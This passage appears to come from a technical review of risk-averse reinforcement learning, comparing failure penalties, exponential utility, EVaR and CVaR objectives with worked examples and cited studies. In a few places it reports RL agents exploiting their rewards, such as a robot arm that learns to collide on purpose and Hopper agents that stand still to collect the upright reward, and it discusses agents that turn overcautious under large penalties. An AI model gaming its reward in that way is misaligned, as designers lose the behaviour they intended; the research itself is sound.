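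The method did better in the paper's own experiments, where failures were more frequent. In a small grid with a lava square, the learned penalty rose as the agent's moves became less reliable. In a harder version of a Safety Gym navigation task, where any collision ended the episode, the method failed far less often than CPO and two other baselines over 10 runs, though its returns were lower. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same difference between value estimates and emphasize that their approach adds no settings to tune.

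### What the size of the penalty does to learning

If the penalty is too small, an agent may learn to fail on purpose. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the version without an extra reward for keeping its distance ended up colliding 100% of the time. A likely reason is that the arm lost points for every step away from the target, while the penalty for a collision was only 0.2 points in the default settings. The designers then let episodes continue after collisions.

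A penalty that is large enough in theory may still fail in practice if ruin is rare. Suppose the two-action task has a hazard of 0.001 and a penalty of 2,000, and the agent can restart after ruin. If the agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, each new outcome moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the value of that outcome. With the value of the working state held at 100, the agent rates the risky action at about 102 and the safe one at 100 as long as nothing goes wrong. A single ruin drops the risky estimate to −108, but 45 uneventful tries bring it back above 100, and ruin happens only once in 1,000 tries on average. With a penalty of 20,000, the recovery would still take only 66 tries. A lower learning rate averages over more outcomes but slows learning.

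Large penalties can also make agents overcautious. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with low and high penalties to follow paths designed to leave a permitted region. They also tested their own method, which uses a known model of the dynamics to correct any action that would make a safe recovery impossible. They tested each method on 10,000 episodes per task.

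| Task | Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Unicycle | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Unicycle | Corrected actions | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor | Corrected actions | 100% | 0.59 m |

On the unicycle, the high penalty eliminated violations but doubled the error. Corrected actions were just as safe and produced half that error, so a better safe policy existed and the penalized agent failed to find it. This fits the theory of Massiani and colleagues, in which a large penalty does not change the best policy but can still cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

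No single penalty size works for every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares penalties of different sizes for proposing unsafe actions, which a safeguard then corrects. Every size tested worked for a pendulum, only the larger ones worked for a quadrotor, and a small one worked best in a navigation task with an obstacle between the agent and its goal. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that large penalties can cause instability, which some researchers address with curriculum learning, where the agent trains on a graded series of tasks.

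Many modern algorithms also encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the agent's choices, with a bonus scaled by a setting called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that with this bonus no finite penalty makes the agent perfectly safe, because it takes every action with some positive probability. If there are two actions, limiting the dangerous one to a one-in-a-million chance requires its value to be lower than the safe one's by about 14 times the temperature, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, though, the agent's most likely action is always safe, and engineers often deploy only that action after training. In a test with Hopper and a penalty of 500, higher temperatures made the robot more resistant to disturbances, but some agents learned to stand still and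 collect the reward for staying upright.

### Where a penalty is enough

A penalty works best when the agent can avoid failure with certainty, failure soon follows a mistake, and training takes place in a simulator. The designer can then set the penalty well above the minimum needed without knowing that minimum exactly, and the main drawback is slower learning. A penalty also makes sense when some risk is unavoidable but the designer can quantify the harm of failure, as an insurer might for a damaged machine.

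A failure penalty is less suitable when the designer has a target probability of ruin rather than a value for ruin in units of reward. In the endless two-action task, ruin is certain if the penalty is below 101 and never happens if it is above 101. At exactly 101, the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so it has no reason to prefer a policy with a 5% chance of ruin, for example. Algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers adjust the penalty automatically to meet such a target.

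A penalty for bankruptcy also doesn't help much when gains and losses compound. In the 60% betting game, an agent can avoid the penalty by betting 99.9% of its wealth each time, because its wealth then never reaches exactly zero. After 10 rounds its expected wealth is 6.18 times its starting wealth, almost as much as if it had bet everything each time. But in more than 95% of runs it has lost at least twice and holds less than a thousandth of its starting wealth.

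Finally, the agent needs to know which states carry the penalty. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer specifies them in advance. Without that information, an agent learns about the penalty only by failing, which is too late if the failure happens outside a simulation.

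## What does exponential utility change, and where does it stop protecting?

A designer who doesn't know what penalty to assign to ruin can leave the rewards unchanged and change how the agent averages over its returns. One way is to apply an exponential utility function to the return. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) credit Howard and Matheson with introducing this approach to Markov decision processes in 1972.

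### From a utility function to a sure amount

A utility function turns a return into a measure of how much the agent values it. Exponential utility is

u(R) = [1 − exp(−βR)]/β

with β above 0 for a risk-averse agent. The curve rises steeply at low returns and flattens at high ones, so losing a point hurts more than gaining one helps. The agent maximizes the average of u(R) instead of the average of R.

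Utilities are hard to read, so it helps to convert them back into points. The sure amount c that is worth as much as the gamble satisfies u(c) = E[u(R)], and solving for c gives the entropic risk measure, or ERM:

ERM(R) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]

For example, a coin flip for 0 or 100 points averages 50. Its ERM is 38 at β = 0.01 and about 7 at β = 0.1. Some papers, including Granados and Pacheco's, reverse the sign of β.

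When β is small, one can expand the exponential and then the logarithm:

E[exp(−βR)] ≈ 1 − βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²]

log E[exp(−βR)] ≈ −βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²)

ERM(R) ≈ E[R] − (β/2)Var(R)

As β approaches 0, the ERM approaches the ordinary mean. For small β, it is approximately the mean minus half of β times the variance. In the 100-step version of the two-action task, always-risky has a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 107, so by this approximation always-safe becomes better at β ≈ 0.016. The exact threshold is about 0.019.

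The approximation is much less accurate for rare disasters. At β = 0.05, a 1% chance of losing 99 points is equivalent to a sure loss of 3.4 points under the approximation, but 17.5 under the exact ERM.

### The price of a chance of ruin

Suppose that an agent has a future worth L points and an action would destroy it with probability p. The smallest extra reward for which the agent takes the risk is

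(1/β) log[1 + p(exp(βL) − 1)]

In the endless two-action task with γ = 0.99, always playing safe gives a discounted future reward of L = 99. The table shows the extra reward an agent needs to accept a 1% hazard, and the largest hazard it accepts for the risky action's 2 extra points.

| β | Extra reward demanded for a 1% hazard | Largest hazard accepted for 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1 in 50 |
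| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 in 84 |
| 0.05 | 17.5 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 | 94 | about 1 in 10⁴² |

For very small hazards, the agent acts as if ruin meant losing (exp(βL) − 1)/β points, where L is the future reward it actually loses. With L = 99, that is about 2,800 points at β = 0.05 and 199,000 at β = 0.1. Exponential utility therefore works like a failure penalty that grows automatically with the continuation value, and the designer can set it without knowing the hazard.

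But this protection is limited, because the extra reward required to accept a risk of ruin can never exceed L, however large β is. An action that gives 100 extra points now and causes certain ruin has a higher return in every outcome than a safe future worth 99, so no utility function that increases with the return can reject it. If ruin involves a harm that the rewards leave out, such as an injured bystander, raising β doesn't account for that harm. The limit also falls with the continuation value, so an agent with little future reward to lose will risk ruin for little extra reward.

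The probability of ruin that the agent will accept also never reaches zero. At β = 0.1, it will take a 1-in-100,000 chance of ruin for 2 extra points, and if it gets the same offer at every step, it will eventually be ruined. Raising β reduces this problem in practice, but β = 1 causes other problems once the agent has to learn.

The right β also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by w has the same effect as multiplying β by w:

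ERM_β(wR) = w × ERM_{wβ}(R)

If a designer starts recording rewards in cents instead of dollars but leaves β at 0.01, the agent behaves as if β were 1 per dollar. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, warn that any value of β is calibrated to a particular range of rewards. With expected return, changing the units does not change the best policy.

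### Why the exponential permits a Bellman equation

Most ways of penalizing risk make planning harder, because what the agent should do next may depend on what it has already earned. Exponential utility avoids this because the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp[−β(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)] = exp(−βr₀) × exp(−βr₁) × exp(−βr₂) × …

Let W(s) be the expected value of exp(−β × future return) from state s under the best policy. The agent wants W to be small. The reward on the present step contributes one factor, and the future contributes the rest, so

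W(s) = minₐ exp(−βr(s, a)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

Writing V(s) = −(1/β) log W(s) turns this into an equation in points:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) − (1/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βV(s′)) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation without discounting, except that the ERM replaces the average over next states. Past rewards multiply the exponential utility of every remaining option by the same factor, so they don't affect the decision. An agent that has earned 10,000 points is as cautious as one that has earned 10, which is convenient for planning but odd when stakes grow with wealth. For instance, in a single round of the coin toss that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, the agent bets only if its wealth is below about 0.5/β.

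In the exact solution to the 100-step task, the agent takes the risk whenever its continuation value is below (1/β) log[1 + 100(exp(2β) − 1)], which happens near the end of the run.

| β | Takes the risk when V is below | Steps on which it gambles | Chance of ruin | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | all 100 | 63% | 190 |
| 0.01 | 111 | last 55 | 42% | 172 |
| 0.02 | 81 | last 39 | 32% | 158 |
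| 0.05 | 49 | last 22 | 20% | 138 |
| 0.1 | 31 | last 14 | 13% | 125 |
| 1 | 6.5 | last 3 | 3% | 106 |

At β = 0.02 the agent already ranks always-safe above always-risky, but its best policy still ends in ruin about a third of the time, which a comparison of only those two policies would miss. A longer run doesn't change the number of steps on which this agent gambles. In a run of 1,000 steps, it still gambles on only the last 39, while an agent that maximizes expected return gambles on the last 110. Even an infinitely risk-averse agent gambles on the last step, because it has no future reward left to lose.

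The product rule also works in tasks with no fixed length, as long as they end. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, study undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a final state. They prove that if the best ERM is finite, a stationary policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can achieve it. For a fixed policy, the equation for W is linear, so standard methods such as value iteration and linear programming carry over with small changes. Earlier proofs required rewards to be all positive or all negative, but this one allows a mixture.

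The ERM can be minus infinity even when the expected loss is modest. For example, a process might lose 0.2 points a step and continue with probability 0.9. The chance of lasting k more steps shrinks like 0.9^k, but the weight on that outcome grows like exp(0.2βk). Once β exceeds about 0.53, the weight grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the ERM is minus infinity, although the process loses only about 2 points on average. If this happens under every policy, the objective can't identify the best one. The two-action task avoids this problem because its rewards are never negative.

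### Discounting and a chance of ending come apart

Murphy interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. This interpretation is exact for expected return, but Su and colleagues show that it fails for a risk-averse agent. In their example, a process with a single action gives a reward of −0.2 per step, and γ is 0.9. With discounting, the return is deterministic, so the ERM is the same for every β. When the process instead ends with probability 0.1 at each step, its length is random and the ERM falls as β rises.

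The endless two-action task shows how much this can matter to a decision about ruin. There are also two ways to combine the ERM with discounting. A static ERM applies the formula once, to the whole discounted return. A recursive ERM applies it at every step, to the value of the next state:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−βV(s′)) ]

With γ = 0.99 and β = 0, all of these models give always-safe a value of 100 and always-risky a value of about 151. With β = 0.1, they recommend three different policies:

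| Model | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Static ERM of the discounted return | Safe for about 260 steps, then risky at every step |
| Recursive ERM | Always safe |
| ERM of the total reward, with a 1% chance of a harmless end after each step | Always risky |

Under the static version, the agent's behavior changes over time because discounting shrinks later stakes, and smaller stakes make the agent less cautious. By the rule for changing units, the ERM of γR is γ times the ERM of R with parameter γβ. After t steps, the agent's effective β is therefore 0.1 × 0.99^t. Once this drops to about 0.0075, 2 extra points are enough to justify a 1% hazard, and the agent takes the risk repeatedly until it is ruined. The agent might still pass a 200-step test without ever taking the risk.

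The recursive version keeps β constant. In this task it plays safe forever if β is above about 0.013.

In the third version, the agent prefers the risky action at every β. Always-safe earns 1 point a step for 100 steps on average, while always-risky earns 3 points a step for about 50. Always-risky is at least as likely as always-safe to exceed any given total. A cautious agent tries to avoid low returns, and in this model a harmless end can cause one by coming before the agent has earned much. The risky action reduces that danger because it earns faster. An objective computed from the return does not distinguish ruin from a harmless end.

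Su and colleagues conclude that using a discount factor to represent termination is inappropriate when the objective is risk-averse. A designer therefore has to decide what the discount factor means before choosing β. If it represents a real chance that the task will end, the third row applies, and exponential utility gives no protection in this task.

Mortensen and Talebi treat the static and recursive versions as different modelling choices. A static ERM measures the risk of a whole run and is often easier to interpret, but it may let the agent enter high-risk states. A recursive ERM discourages entering those states at every step, but may be too conservative for some applications. With discounting, its best policy can also be stationary, which is a practical advantage.

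### A risk level in place of β

Few designers would know whether they want β to be 0.02 or 0.05. Su and colleagues address this with entropic value at risk, or EVaR, which takes a level α between 0 and 1:

EVaR_α(R) = the highest value, over all β > 0, of ERM_β(R) + (log α)/β

EVaR equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0. The formula comes from a standard probability bound. For any β, the probability that the return is at most x is no more than exp[β(x − ERM_β(R))]. Setting this bound equal to α and solving for x gives the expression above. EVaR is therefore the highest level for which this type of bound guarantees that the return falls to that level or below with probability at most α.

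Because the formula for EVaR optimizes over β, changing the units of reward doesn't change which policy is chosen. EVaR also approximates conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of returns, but is easier to optimize. Su and colleagues' algorithm solves the ERM problem for a grid of β values and keeps the policy with the best EVaR. This policy is again stationary.

EVaR is more cautious than you would expect from its level α, because the bound behind it is loose. In the 100-step task, it ranks always-safe above always-risky at any α below about 0.70, even though only 28% of always-risky runs earn less than 100.

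Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a version of gambler's ruin. The gambler starts with 1 to 7 units of capital, chosen at random, and can quit or bet any whole number of the units it holds. It wins each bet with probability 0.68. The game ends if the gambler quits, reaches the cap of 7 or goes broke. The reward is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. Su and colleagues computed a policy for each of four EVaR levels and simulated 7,000 games.

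| Level α | Policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Quits at once | 1 to 7, all equally likely |
| 0.4 | Bets 1 unit while it has more than 1, otherwise quits | 1 or 7 |
| 0.7 | Plays until it is broke or reaches the cap | −1 or 7 |
| 0.9 | Does the same with bigger bets | −1 or 7 |

The policy at 0.4 never goes broke. Under the standard formula for this kind of game, it has a 74% chance of finishing with 7 and a 26% chance of finishing with 1, for an average of 5.4, compared with 4 for quitting at once. A gambler that always bets 1 unit, including its last, averages 6.0 but goes broke 12% of the time.

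At α = 0.2 the gambler gives up the extra 1.4 units without becoming any safer from ruin, because EVaR depends on the worst outcomes whether or not they are ruinous. The betting policy has a 26% chance of finishing with 1, which is above the 20% level, so its EVaR is exactly 1. Quitting at once has only a 14% chance of finishing with 1, so its EVaR is slightly higher.

The bigger bets at 0.9 are harder to explain. With odds this favourable, small bets give the best chance of reaching the cap. From a capital of 4, betting 1 unit at a time reaches it 96% of the time, while starting with a bet of 3 reaches it at most 85% of the time. If the only possible results are −1 and 7, any agent that prefers more capital to less should choose the smaller bets, whatever its attitude to risk.

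### How much data the agent needs

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the hazard. Learning it gets much harder as β rises, because the agent's choices then depend on events it will hardly ever see. At β = 0.1, it should refuse 2 points whenever the hazard exceeds 1 in 90,000. To distinguish such a hazard from zero, it needs roughly 90,000 trials of the risky action, and at β = 1 no practical amount of testing would be enough.

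Mortensen and Talebi prove a general version of this for recursive ERM. They assume a simulator that produces a sample outcome for any state and action on request. Their algorithm takes the same number of samples for each pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them and solves the resulting model. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that suffices to estimate all action values to within ε is, apart from logarithmic factors,

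SA/[ε²(1−γ)²β²] × exp[2β/(1−γ)]

They also show that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least about

SA/(ε²β²) × exp[β/(1−γ)]

For expected return, the corresponding number is SA/[ε²(1−γ)³], which has no exponential factor. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same algorithm more carefully and remove the 2 from the exponent in the first formula. The two bounds now differ only by a power of the effective horizon.

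At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the improvement reduces the exponential factor from about 490 million to 22,000. But rewards in the two-action task go up to 3, which is equivalent to tripling β, and even the reduced factor is then about 10¹³. The two-action task needs far fewer samples than this factor suggests, since it has only one unknown probability. The bounds describe the hardest tasks of a given size, and they show that a designer can't raise β or the horizon freely and expect a better algorithm to make up the difference.

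Assuming a simulator also favors the agent, because it lets the agent sample the risky action 90,000 times without being ruined. An agent that had to run the same tests in the real world would be taking the risk it was trying to measure.

An agent could instead learn from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, without trying anything new. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies this setting. Its algorithm lowers the estimated reward of actions that have few records, so the agent tends to avoid them. The data therefore have to cover what the best policy would do, but not every dangerous alternative. This suits tasks where experienced operators have kept records of safe practice. The exponential dependence on β/(1−γ) remains, and a lower bound again shows that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

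### Learning without a model

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate a little toward the reward plus the value of the state that came next. This rule doesn't work with exponential utility, because the average over next states is inside a logarithm. If the agent puts a single sample into the formula, the logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary risk-neutral update.

In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Shen, Tobia and colleagues avoided the problem by applying a utility function to each prediction error. With an exponential function, a bad surprise moves the estimate much more than a good surprise of the same size. They derived a Q-learning algorithm for a family of utility functions, proved that it converges and used it to model how people behave in an investment task.

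Thoppe and colleagues propose two other algorithms. The first quickly updates a running average of the exponentials and more slowly moves its value estimates toward the logarithm of that average. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values. If a simulator supplies the samples, the error after n updates shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The second algorithm estimates the exponential quantities directly and needs only one learning rate. It also converges, but they prove how fast only for a simplified problem with a single unknown.

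The stated target is the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. This static objective applies a smaller β to later risks, but the equation behind the algorithms keeps β constant, so they find the best policy for the recursive entropic risk measure (ERM) instead. In an example where the agent loses 10 points a step in a ruined state, setting β = 0.1 lowers the value of the risky action from 0.9 to −47.6, so the agent chooses the safe action, which is worth 0.

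These guarantees require learning rates that shrink over time, so that the agent averages over its whole history. With a constant rate, rare ruin causes the same problem as under a failure penalty. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 should require about 31 extra points to take the risk. But if it averages the exponentials with that learning rate, it needs only 88 uneventful tries after a ruin to rate the risky action higher again.

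Large problems need neural networks, and exponential utility can cause numerical errors when training them. For a return of 100 and β = 1, the network's training target is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent accurately.

Granados and Pacheco showed the effect on CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. They trained networks to predict the exponentiated return at four settings of β, two risk-averse and two risk-seeking. The predictions and the gradients used to update the networks were almost zero in the risk-averse settings and orders of magnitude too large in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four settings produced a good policy.

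The remedy starts by having the network output the exponent rather than the exponential, which keeps its outputs at a manageable size. The gradient still contains a factor of the form exp(x)[exp(x) − exp(y)], where x is the prediction and y the target. The algorithm divides out the larger exponential, which leaves a term between −1 and 1. It then rescales what is left by a constant chosen for each batch and clips the exponent to a fixed range. With these changes, the algorithm learned optimal policies on CartPole under all four settings.

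The full algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Granados and Pacheco tested it on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, over 10 runs each. They added random noise to the reward in part of each robot's track. Their agents mostly avoided the noisy part and, on all three robots, earned higher returns than an earlier actor-critic method for exponential utility. They did about as well overall as a method that penalizes the variability of rewards, and better on Ant.

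The noise averages zero and does the robot no lasting harm, so these tests measure aversion to variable rewards rather than protection from ruin. Granados and Pacheco come closer to testing that protection with a small grid containing a cliff, where an agent that falls loses 10 points and the episode ends. An agent that learned a table of exponential values took a longer path away from the edge when it was moderately risk-averse. With β = 10, the values became so extreme that the agent could no longer find its way to the goal. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that even their stabilized version may fail in some settings, and that β needs tuning for each task. For the simulated robots, they chose it from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05.

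## Does optimizing the worst outcomes with CVaR prevent ruin?

An agent can maximize the average of only its worst returns instead of the average of all of them. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and banking regulations use it to measure market risk. In the two-action task, maximizing CVaR keeps the chance of ruin in a single run low, and the designer can choose roughly how low. This protection can disappear if the agent has already had bad luck, or if every available policy is riskier than the chosen level.

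### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. CVaR at level α is the average return within that worst fraction. As with EVaR, α = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and lower values of α make the objective more risk-averse.

Suppose a policy returns 100 points in 90% of runs, 50 in 6% and 0 in 4%. At α = 0.05 the VaR is 50, because only 4% of runs return 0. The worst 5% of runs consists of the 4% that return 0 and another 1% that return 50, so the CVaR is (4 × 0 + 1 × 50)/5 = 10. If the worst 4% of runs lost a million points each, the VaR would still be 50. An agent that maximizes VaR therefore ignores ruin if the probability of ruin is below α.

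Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a way to calculate VaR and optimize CVaR at the same time, which they applied to investment portfolios. It rests on the formula

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] }

where (y − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold y, or zero if there is no shortfall. In the example, y = 0 gives 0, y = 50 gives 50 − 20 × 2 = 10, and y = 100 gives 100 − 20 × 7 = −40. The best threshold is 50, which is the VaR, and the value there is the CVaR. The formula replaces an average over an unknown tail with an ordinary expectation, which is much easier to optimize.

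### The chance of ruin that CVaR accepts

If ruin gives the lowest returns and its probability δ is below α, all the ruined runs fall in the worst α fraction of runs, which CVaR averages, and they make up a share δ/α of it. At α = 0.05, a 1% chance of ruin therefore makes up 20% of that average's weight. A policy that earns 100 points with probability 0.99 and 0 points if ruined has a mean of 99 but a CVaR of 80.

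In the 100-step version of the two-action task, CVaR ranks always-safe above always-risky at any α below about 0.53. The best policy again plays safe first and gambles at the end. Suppose that the agent already plans to gamble on its last n steps and considers starting one step earlier. Survivors would earn 2 more points, but runs that end in ruin during the first n gambles would fall 3 points further behind them. The change in CVaR is

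2 − (3/α)(1 − 0.99^n)

so the agent adds gambles until its chance of ruin reaches about 2α/3.

| α | Steps on which it gambles | Chance of ruin | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 100 | 63% | 190 |
| 0.5 | last 41 | 34% | 160 |
| 0.2 | last 15 | 14% | 127 |
| 0.1 | last 7 | 7% | 113 |
| 0.05 | last 4 | 4% | 108 |
| 0.01 | last 1 | 1% | 102 |

The limit of 2α/3 hardly depends on the hazard. With a hazard of one in 10,000 and α = 0.05, an agent in a long run gambles on the last 339 steps and has a 3.3% chance of ruin. A designer who instead uses a fixed failure penalty or a fixed β has to know the hazard to get a particular chance of ruin. Like EVaR, CVaR also chooses the same policy whatever the units of reward.

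However, α applies to one run. If an operator starts a new 100-step run whenever the last one ends, and ruin in one run prevents all later runs, an agent with α = 0.05 is more likely than not to be ruined within 18 runs. In that case, the designer should treat the whole series as a single run.

CVaR stops distinguishing between policies once their probability of ruin exceeds α. If every ruined run has a return of 0, a policy with a 6% chance of ruin and one with a 60% chance both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.05. The same can happen when ruined runs earn different amounts, as in the two-action task. An agent that gambles on its first six steps and then plays safe has a 5.9% chance of ruin, compared with 63% for always-risky. Both have a CVaR of about 9 because they share the same worst 5% of runs, which end within the first six steps. This matters most where some danger is unavoidable. If even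 the best treatment has a 6% death rate, α has to be well above 0.06 for CVaR to rank it above a worse one.

### Gambling after a bad start

Static CVaR, like static ERM, is applied to the return of the whole run. An agent with exponential utility can ignore its past rewards because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. CVaR has no such property, so the ordinary Bellman equation doesn't work for it.

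One remedy uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a fixed threshold y, the agent minimizes its expected shortfall below y, and to do this it needs to know only its present state and its total reward so far. One can therefore add the total to the state, solve the enlarged problem for each y and keep the best result. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits this augmented state to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it in 2011. For runs of fixed length, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that some deterministic policy on the augmented state is optimal.

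Tracking the total makes the problem larger, since the total can take a continuous range of values. The agent also gets no feedback until the end of the run, when the shortfall is known. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads that feedback over all the steps without changing the objective. Its algorithms put the total on a grid and find policies for every risk level in a single run.

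The threshold also explains how an agent's caution changes during a run. The agent is cautious only while it could still finish either above or below y. When its total is so low that it will finish below y whatever it does, each extra point reduces the shortfall by one point, so it acts like an agent that maximizes expected return. When it is certain to finish above y, extra points do not improve the objective.

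Suppose that before the first step of the 100-step task, the agent has a 5% chance of being fined 300 points. Every fined run ends with 0 points or less, and every other run ends with at least 3. At α = 0.05 the worst 5% of runs are exactly the fined ones, so a fined agent maximizes its expected return by gambling on all 100 steps, which gives it a 63% chance of ruin. If the agent isn't fined, nothing it does affects the CVaR, so the objective doesn't discourage it from gambling on every step.

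If the fined agent instead recalculated the CVaR of its remaining rewards at α = 0.05, it would gamble on only the last four steps. Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best when the agent applies the same criterion later. An agent that sticks to the original plan effectively uses a new risk level after each event. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) calculates these levels for a small example. An agent that starts at a level of 0.4 moves to 0.5 after the worse of two possible transitions and to 0.25 after the better one, so bad luck makes it less cautious. In the example of the fine, the level jumps from 0.05 to 1.

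This behaviour makes sense for a fund manager paid only on the year's total, but not for a robot whose earlier losses don't affect the value of keeping it intact.

### A decomposition that overstates safety

Many researchers thought tracking the total was impractical, and in 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead. The risk level is always between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid.

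Their method uses the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary can change the probabilities of different outcomes but can multiply each by at most 1/α. CVaR is the lowest average return the adversary can achieve. At each step the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by some factor, and the risk level in that state becomes α times that factor. The method finds the best action for every combination of state and risk level.

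Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can accept 0 points or take a gamble that gives 100 points with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. In the second, it gets 10 points.

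If the agent plans to accept the 0, its CVaR is 0, because the worst half of its runs all pay 0. If it plans to gamble, the worst half consists of all the runs that pay −50 and some that pay 10, so its CVaR is their average, −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error occurs because the method lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has moved. The agent gambles if the adversary puts more than 60% of the weight on the first state, and accepts the 0 if the adversary puts less. The adversary's best choice is exactly 60%, which gives 4 points under either action. A real agent must commit to one plan, and the adversary can then choose the weights that hurt that plan most.

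Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms with the same flaw, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the risk level. Methods that track the total are unaffected, and a similar decomposition works for VaR. The corresponding published decomposition for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed.

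*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains that the error occurs when the adversary's best reweighting of whole runs requires a risk level at which the policy would have taken a different action. No consistent sequence of risk levels then exists, so the method uses a weaker adversary. The calculated value is therefore never lower than the policy's true CVaR, and any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

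They also prove that the approach can't produce a single policy that is optimal for every initial risk level, which is one of its main attractions. In a three-action version of the counterexample, the best choice in the first state is the second action for an initial α of 0.25, the third action for 0.5 and the first action for 0.75. But the risk level on reaching that state is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level has to choose the same action each time, so it is wrong for at least two of the three initial levels. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

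### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR avoids time inconsistency by working step by step, like the recursive ERM:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α(V(s′)) ]

With nested CVaR, the agent doesn't need to remember its total, and past losses don't change its behaviour. In the two-action task, nested CVaR at α = 0.05 treats the 1% hazard as 20% on every step. In the endless version with γ = 0.99, the agent would need 19.8 extra points to take the risk, so it always plays safe, as it does at any α below about 0.5. In the 100-step version, it gambles on the last five steps and has a 4.9% chance of ruin.

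Applying CVaR at every step can make the agent extremely pessimistic over a long run. Under nested CVaR, the always-risky agent has about a 2-in-10-billion chance of surviving 100 steps, while its true chance is 37%. The distortion is worse if ruin takes several setbacks. Suppose an agent is ruined only after three bad steps in a row, each with probability 0.05. The true probability of ruin is 1 in 8,000, and static CVaR at α = 0.05 raises it to 1 in 400. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability of each bad step by 20, which raises it from 0.05 to 1, so ruin becomes certain under the measure.

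Ordinary variation in rewards has the same effect. If each of 100 steps gives 0 or 2 points with equal probability, the total has a static CVaR of about 79 at α = 0.05. The nested CVaR is 0, the worst possible total, although its probability is less than one in 10³⁰.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. In the 100-step task, it values the always-risky policy at 15 points, while static CVaR values it at 9. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that nested CVaR can lead to overly conservative or overly optimistic behaviour.

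*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compared the static and nested objectives on a financial problem. The agent traded shares daily to offset the risk of a one-year option on several of them. The static objective reduced the risk at expiry more, as expected, since that is the risk it measures. The nested objective gave consistently lower risk over shorter horizons. As expiry approached, the nested policy's risk fell while the static policy's rose. The static policy is therefore the better choice if the agent will complete the run it planned for, but not if it may have to start partway through.

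### Blindness to success

Even if static CVaR is the right objective, an agent may have trouble learning to maximize it. The standard method, CVaR policy gradient, runs the current policy many times, keeps only the worst fraction α of runs, and adjusts the policy to make the worst of these less likely. At α = 0.05, it discards 95% of the runs.

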